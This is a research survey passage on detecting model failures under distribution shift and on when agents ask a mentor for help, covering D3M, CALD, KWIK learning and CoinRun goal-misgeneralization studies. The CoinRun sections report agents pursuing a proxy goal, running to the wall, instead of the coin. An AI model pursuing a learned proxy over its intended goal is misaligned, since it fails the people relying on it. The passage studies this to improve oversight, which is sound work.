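The Detectron needs the training data at deployment and has to train new models for each batch. D3M (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*) avoids both by sampling many versions of a network's last layer and recording the one that disagrees most with the average prediction. With 50 inputs, it detected 74 percent of CIFAR-10.1 batches, 99 percent of Camelyon17 batches and 69 percent of heart disease batches. The paper compares D3M with the Detectron results that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, but D3M's limit was 10 percent, which gives it an advantage. The sampled layers mostly agreed with one another, so D3M also draws a random label from each one's predicted probabilities. This adds disagreement from noise, since even two identical rules would often draw different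 labels for a picture of a cow beside a camel.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) replaced the Detectron's disagreement loss and improved its detection on a version of the heart disease task with five classes. The old and new losses are equivalent for two classes.

CALD, from Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapts the idea to foundation models for tables. It briefly retrains a model's final layers to contradict its own answers on a new batch while still answering a labelled set of familiar examples correctly. If the loss on the familiar examples ends up unusually low, contradicting the model on the batch interfered little with them, and CALD raises an alarm. The researchers tried it with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 shifts, of which seven lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points and seven did not. Averaging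 their results for each group gives:

| Score | Harmful batches flagged | Harmless batches left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Probability of the top class | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| CALD with TabICL | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The distance measure flagged almost any change. On one set of income records, it flagged every batch even though the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, while CALD flagged none. But CALD's lead over a plain confidence score is modest and depends on the model. The researchers also chose CALD's learning rate using data they knew had shifted, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate. CALD also flagged at least 98 percent of harmless batches on a set of bank marketing records, with either model.

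They explain the false alarms by proving that the change in accuracy depends only on how much weight the shift moves onto or off the inputs the model gets wrong. A monitor without labels can't identify those inputs.

### Changes that the inputs don't show

None of these tests detects concept shift, because they use only inputs. Suppose a customer who accepted every tile above 0.40 metres now accepts only those above 0.50. The factory's output is unchanged, so a tile of 0.45 metres is no more unusual than before. The rules that fit the old labels all put the cut-off near 0.40, so they all accept this tile. The model is now wrong on 10 percent of tiles, but neither novelty nor disagreement has changed. New labels reveal the problem quickly. If someone checks 30 tiles at random, there is about a 96 percent chance that at least one falls between the old and new cut-offs.

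Adding the date as a feature would turn this concept shift into covariate shift, because the right label for a given size and date never changes. But the old labels would cover only past dates, so a rule that switches cut-offs next month would fit them perfectly. Every future tile would be novel, and rules of this kind would disagree about many of them whether or not the customer had changed anything.

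The same change in inputs can have different causes. If the readings of all tiles rise by 0.1 metres, the factory may be making larger tiles, and then a model with a cut-off of 0.40 is still right. Or the sensor may be reading 0.1 metres too high, and then the model wrongly accepts tiles that are really between 0.30 and 0.40 metres. The readings are the same in both cases, but the probability that the customer accepts a tile with a given reading changes only in the second.

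*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by separating changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline. The method reproduces each on older data with known labels, then estimates the model's current performance and how much repairing the fault would improve it. In experiments on real data with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved both estimates. Using the method requires knowing which mechanism changed. In the tile example, someone would have to measure a few tiles by hand to find out, because the readings alone aren't enough.

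## Asking for help: which signal should trigger it

The tests for harmful shift apply to a whole batch of inputs, but an agent in use has to decide for each input whether to act or ask someone, and every question takes up that person's time. Either disagreement among hypotheses or an unfamiliar input could trigger the question, but the answers differ in how widely they apply. If the hypotheses disagree about a cow on sand, one label settles every later cow on sand. Being told that an unfamiliar input, such as a chest X-ray, doesn't belong to the task helps with X-rays and little else, and the agent can only decline to answer until it gets that reply.

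### Asking only when the rules disagree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines the KWIK framework, in which a learner must recognise when it lacks an answer. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each input, the learner either commits to an answer or returns "I don't know" and is then shown the right answer. A single wrong answer fails the run. The chance of failure must stay below a chosen limit, and the number of "I don't know" responses must also be bounded.

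When the hypothesis class is finite and the labels have no noise, a pure disagreement trigger meets these conditions. The learner keeps the version space, as in Mitchell's algorithm, and asks only when the rules in it disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so a class of |H| rules needs at most |H| − 1 questions.

The simplest KWIK learner uses novelty instead. It memorises every label and asks about any input it hasn't seen before. In the paper's example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one patron, the instigator, is there without another, the peacemaker. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, so the memorising learner may need 1,024 questions. There are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the disagreement learner needs at most 89.

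Suppose a fight breaks out when only Ann and Bob are in the bar. One of them must be the instigator and neither can be the peacemaker, which leaves 16 possible assignments. If only Carol and Dave come in the next night, the group is new, but all 16 assignments predict peace, so there is no need to ask. If Ann and Carol come in, some assignments predict a fight and others predict peace.

A learner that settles on one hypothesis can fail to notice that it should ask for help. In another of the paper's examples, an agent travels across a network many times and learns the cost of each stretch it uses. It first takes the middle route, which costs 13. One natural set of weights fits those costs and puts the top route at 14, when it actually costs 12. An agent that adopts those weights will take the middle route forever. A KWIK learner checks whether the observed costs determine the cost of each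 remaining stretch. They don't determine the cost of one kind of stretch on the top route, so it tries that route.

This caution can require many questions. For example, a rule might be a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. With 40 features, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes before finding the right list, but one that must never be wrong may need on the order of a million questions. Noise increases the number further. Under the paper's bound, estimating one probability to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes 185 labels.

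The guarantee against wrong answers also assumes that the true rule is in the class. If all four cow and camel rules label the X-ray a camel, the learner answers "camel" without asking. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) call this assumption a major limitation and study a version that relaxes it.

### Asking when past advice is far away

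*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents an algorithm with a trigger much closer to novelty. The agent can make irreparable mistakes. In each round it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs over all rounds, though it never observes them. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, in the worst case an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

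If the policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn, their algorithm avoids this. It has two triggers:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks at random. The answer changes the weights of the candidate policies.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy according to the weights and sees which action that policy proposes. It asks if the input lies farther than a set radius from every earlier query on which the mentor took that action.

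Neither trigger detects disagreement. Two candidate policies with equal weights could propose opposite actions, and the agent would follow whichever it drew, provided the input was close to an earlier example of that action. The second trigger depends on the mentor's answers as well as the inputs, so it doesn't strictly measure novelty either. Suppose a photograph is close to one that the mentor called a cow, but the chosen policy proposes "camel". The nearest example labeled "camel" may be far away, so the agent asks for help even though the input is familiar.

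The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. The second limit relies on an assumption called local generalization, which says that the harm from using the mentor's action from a similar input is at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. Whether this assumption holds again depends on the representation. If the distance ignores the animal, a cow on sand is at distance zero from a camel on sand, and the assumption implies that confusing them does no harm.

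The share of rounds with a question falls to zero, though possibly very slowly. For inputs with n dimensions, the bound on the number of questions in T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten.

### The coin at the right-hand wall

The best-studied practical case is CoinRun, a platform game in which "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to run and jump past obstacles to a coin beside the right-hand wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the wall. They call this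 goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is like a picture of a cow on sand, because the coin, platforms and monsters are all familiar and only their arrangement is new. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy "distinguishing levels", and checks that its agents fail on them because they pursue the proxy, not because they lack skill.

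The training levels also fit a third goal, "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through. But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin.

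Other features besides position can also be confounded with a goal. The same researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. If a person had meant the shape, the agent could have corrected this by asking one question, whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

More varied training also helps. When the coin's position was random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent was much better at finding misplaced coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But a designer can add such levels only after thinking of the ambiguity, and asking for help is meant to handle ambiguities nobody anticipated.

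### When the agent asked

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could avoid this problem by asking for help. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels of the second kind. At each step, a score determined whether the agent took its own action or the expert's. They compared scoring methods at equal rates of asking, so that no method could do better just by asking more.

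Five scores used only the probabilities the agent gave its possible actions: the highest probability, the probability of the chosen action, the unnormalised versions of both, and the entropy. The agent did better when any of these scores triggered requests for help than it did without help, and the five scores worked about equally well. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin on the way. In training, the level ended at the coin, so the agent had little or no experience of standing at the wall with the game still running. The scores seem to have detected that unfamiliar situation but missed the earlier one, where the two goals first required different actions.

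The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, Deep-SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary observations into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It did clearly better than the action scores when it used the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when it used the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up very few pixels.

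None of these methods beat asking at random. An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than the five action scores and about as well as the anomaly detector. Random questions are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. The detector with internal features also asked throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between its questions and a coin appearing in the middle.

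To find out how much better a trigger could be, they trained two helpers directly on the test levels, which a deployed system couldn't do. Each chose at every step between the agent's action and the expert's. Both far outperformed the other methods, but they asked at different moments:

| What the helper saw | Asked when a coin was present | Asked when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
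| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second helper had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. A helper can therefore score well on this test by asking at useful moments, without detecting that the goal is in doubt.

### Why the scores missed the coin

An agent's action probabilities measure its doubt about the next move, but two different goals can lead to the same move. If the coin lies ahead on the ground, an agent would run right until it reaches the coin whether its goal is "get the coin" or "go right". If the coin is on a ledge, the two goals lead to different moves only during the few steps when the agent could jump to it. A score based on action probabilities can therefore trigger a request for help only briefly, even though the doubt about the goal exists as soon as the coin appears. To detect that doubt when the coin appears, the agent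 would have to compare the value of the same outcome under each goal, such as touching the coin in the middle of the level.

In CoinRun, a disagreement signal would need hypotheses for both goals, reaching the coin and running right, but ordinary training produces a single policy, which can be quite sure of running right. Training with different random seeds may not produce a policy that pursues the coin, since Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralization consistently across seeds.

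Trinh and colleagues' second explanation is that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin at all. If so, no detector that uses only those features can respond to the coin's position, whether the detector measures novelty or disagreement. The critic doesn't respond to the coin either, which supports this explanation, but the evidence is indirect. The helper with access to the features might have learned to ask near ledges because that was easier, even if the features contained some information about the coin. Training a small classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test.

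The raw-image helper shows that the pixels contain the needed information. But a novelty detector on raw pixels must rank a small misplaced coin above every harmless background change, without guidance about which changes matter to the goal.

### A rule based on time

In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), when the agent asks for help, the mentor takes over for the rest of the level instead of for one step. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda that covers both projects, Plaut reports that the two best methods were simple. One asks when the agent's highest action probability is low, and the other asks at each step with a fixed probability. Neither an ensemble nor Deep-SVDD beat a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

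The second method asks for help at random, so the longer the agent spends on a level, the more likely it is to have asked. If the chance of asking is 1 percent per step, an agent that finishes a level in 20 steps has an 18 percent chance of having asked, and one that is still going after 300 steps has a 95 percent chance. The agent finishes quickly when the coin is on its path and gets stuck at the wall when it isn't, so most of the questions come on levels where it needs help.

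This is also nearly the same as the random baseline that did so well in the first study, so in both studies asking at random steps is hard to beat. Asking based on the highest action probability lost to random asking in the first study but was among the best methods in the second. These results aren't directly comparable, because the second study's random baseline asks only at the start and a mentor who keeps control can go back for a coin that the agent has passed.

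Plaut points out that the time-based rule works only because the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun. An agent that runs to the wall loses some time, but if it destroyed something on the way, it would ask for help only after the damage was done.

CoinRun is also a single game, whereas *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back in 19 environments, including grid mazes, arcade games and simulated robot tasks. No method won consistently, and all of them performed substantially worse than a near-optimal policy trained with access to the test conditions. The researchers attribute the gap to the simple kinds of rule that the methods used, rather than to how the methods chose between candidate rules.

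### One question about the goal

In these experiments the mentor supplies actions, and the agent doesn't learn from them. It may have to ask again on every level, although a single answer about the goal would settle them all. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to ask for that answer directly. Their system, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), works as follows:

1. Train an agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right.
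2. Let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and save the images from its first 50 steps in each, without any reward.
3. Compare these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and produce two hypotheses about what the reward was for. One corresponded to reaching the right end and the other to getting the coin.
4. Show a person one image that scores highly under each hypothesis, and ask which is right.
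5. Train the agent for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

This is the same idea as DivDis, in which unlabelled inputs reveal the rival rules and a few labels choose between them. There is also a version for when nobody is available to answer, which the paper calls prudent. It skips the question and maximises the average of the two rewards. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

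| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The results don't fully support the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge without new reward information. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the person's answer gave it one bit of information about the reward. The prudent version received no such information, and its gain over the ordinary agent was about half as large as the best agent's. The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't easily check the result, which comes from one game in which two hypotheses were enough.

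ACE also needs a batch of new levels before it can find the rival hypotheses, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to stop at the first unusual level. The result does support asking, though. One bit of information about the goal raised the success rate by about 6 points over the prudent version, without anyone supervising individual levels.

### Watching for errors instead

Disagreement among hypotheses and unfamiliar inputs are both stand-ins for what a supervisor mostly cares about, whether the system is about to make a mistake. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches the model's errors, not by whether it catches inputs from another distribution. In CoinRun, a perfect novelty detector would flag every level with a randomly placed coin, but an agent that always moves right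 gets the coin in more than half of them, so most of those requests for help would be unnecessary.

Errors are the better standard for evaluating a trigger, but they are hard to use as the trigger. On the training levels, the CoinRun agent collects the coin about 95 percent of the time, and its few failures come from obstacles or getting stuck. A monitor trained on those failures would learn to predict falls and collisions. Its training data would include no examples of an agent running competently past the coin, because an agent that successfully runs right on those levels also gets the coin.
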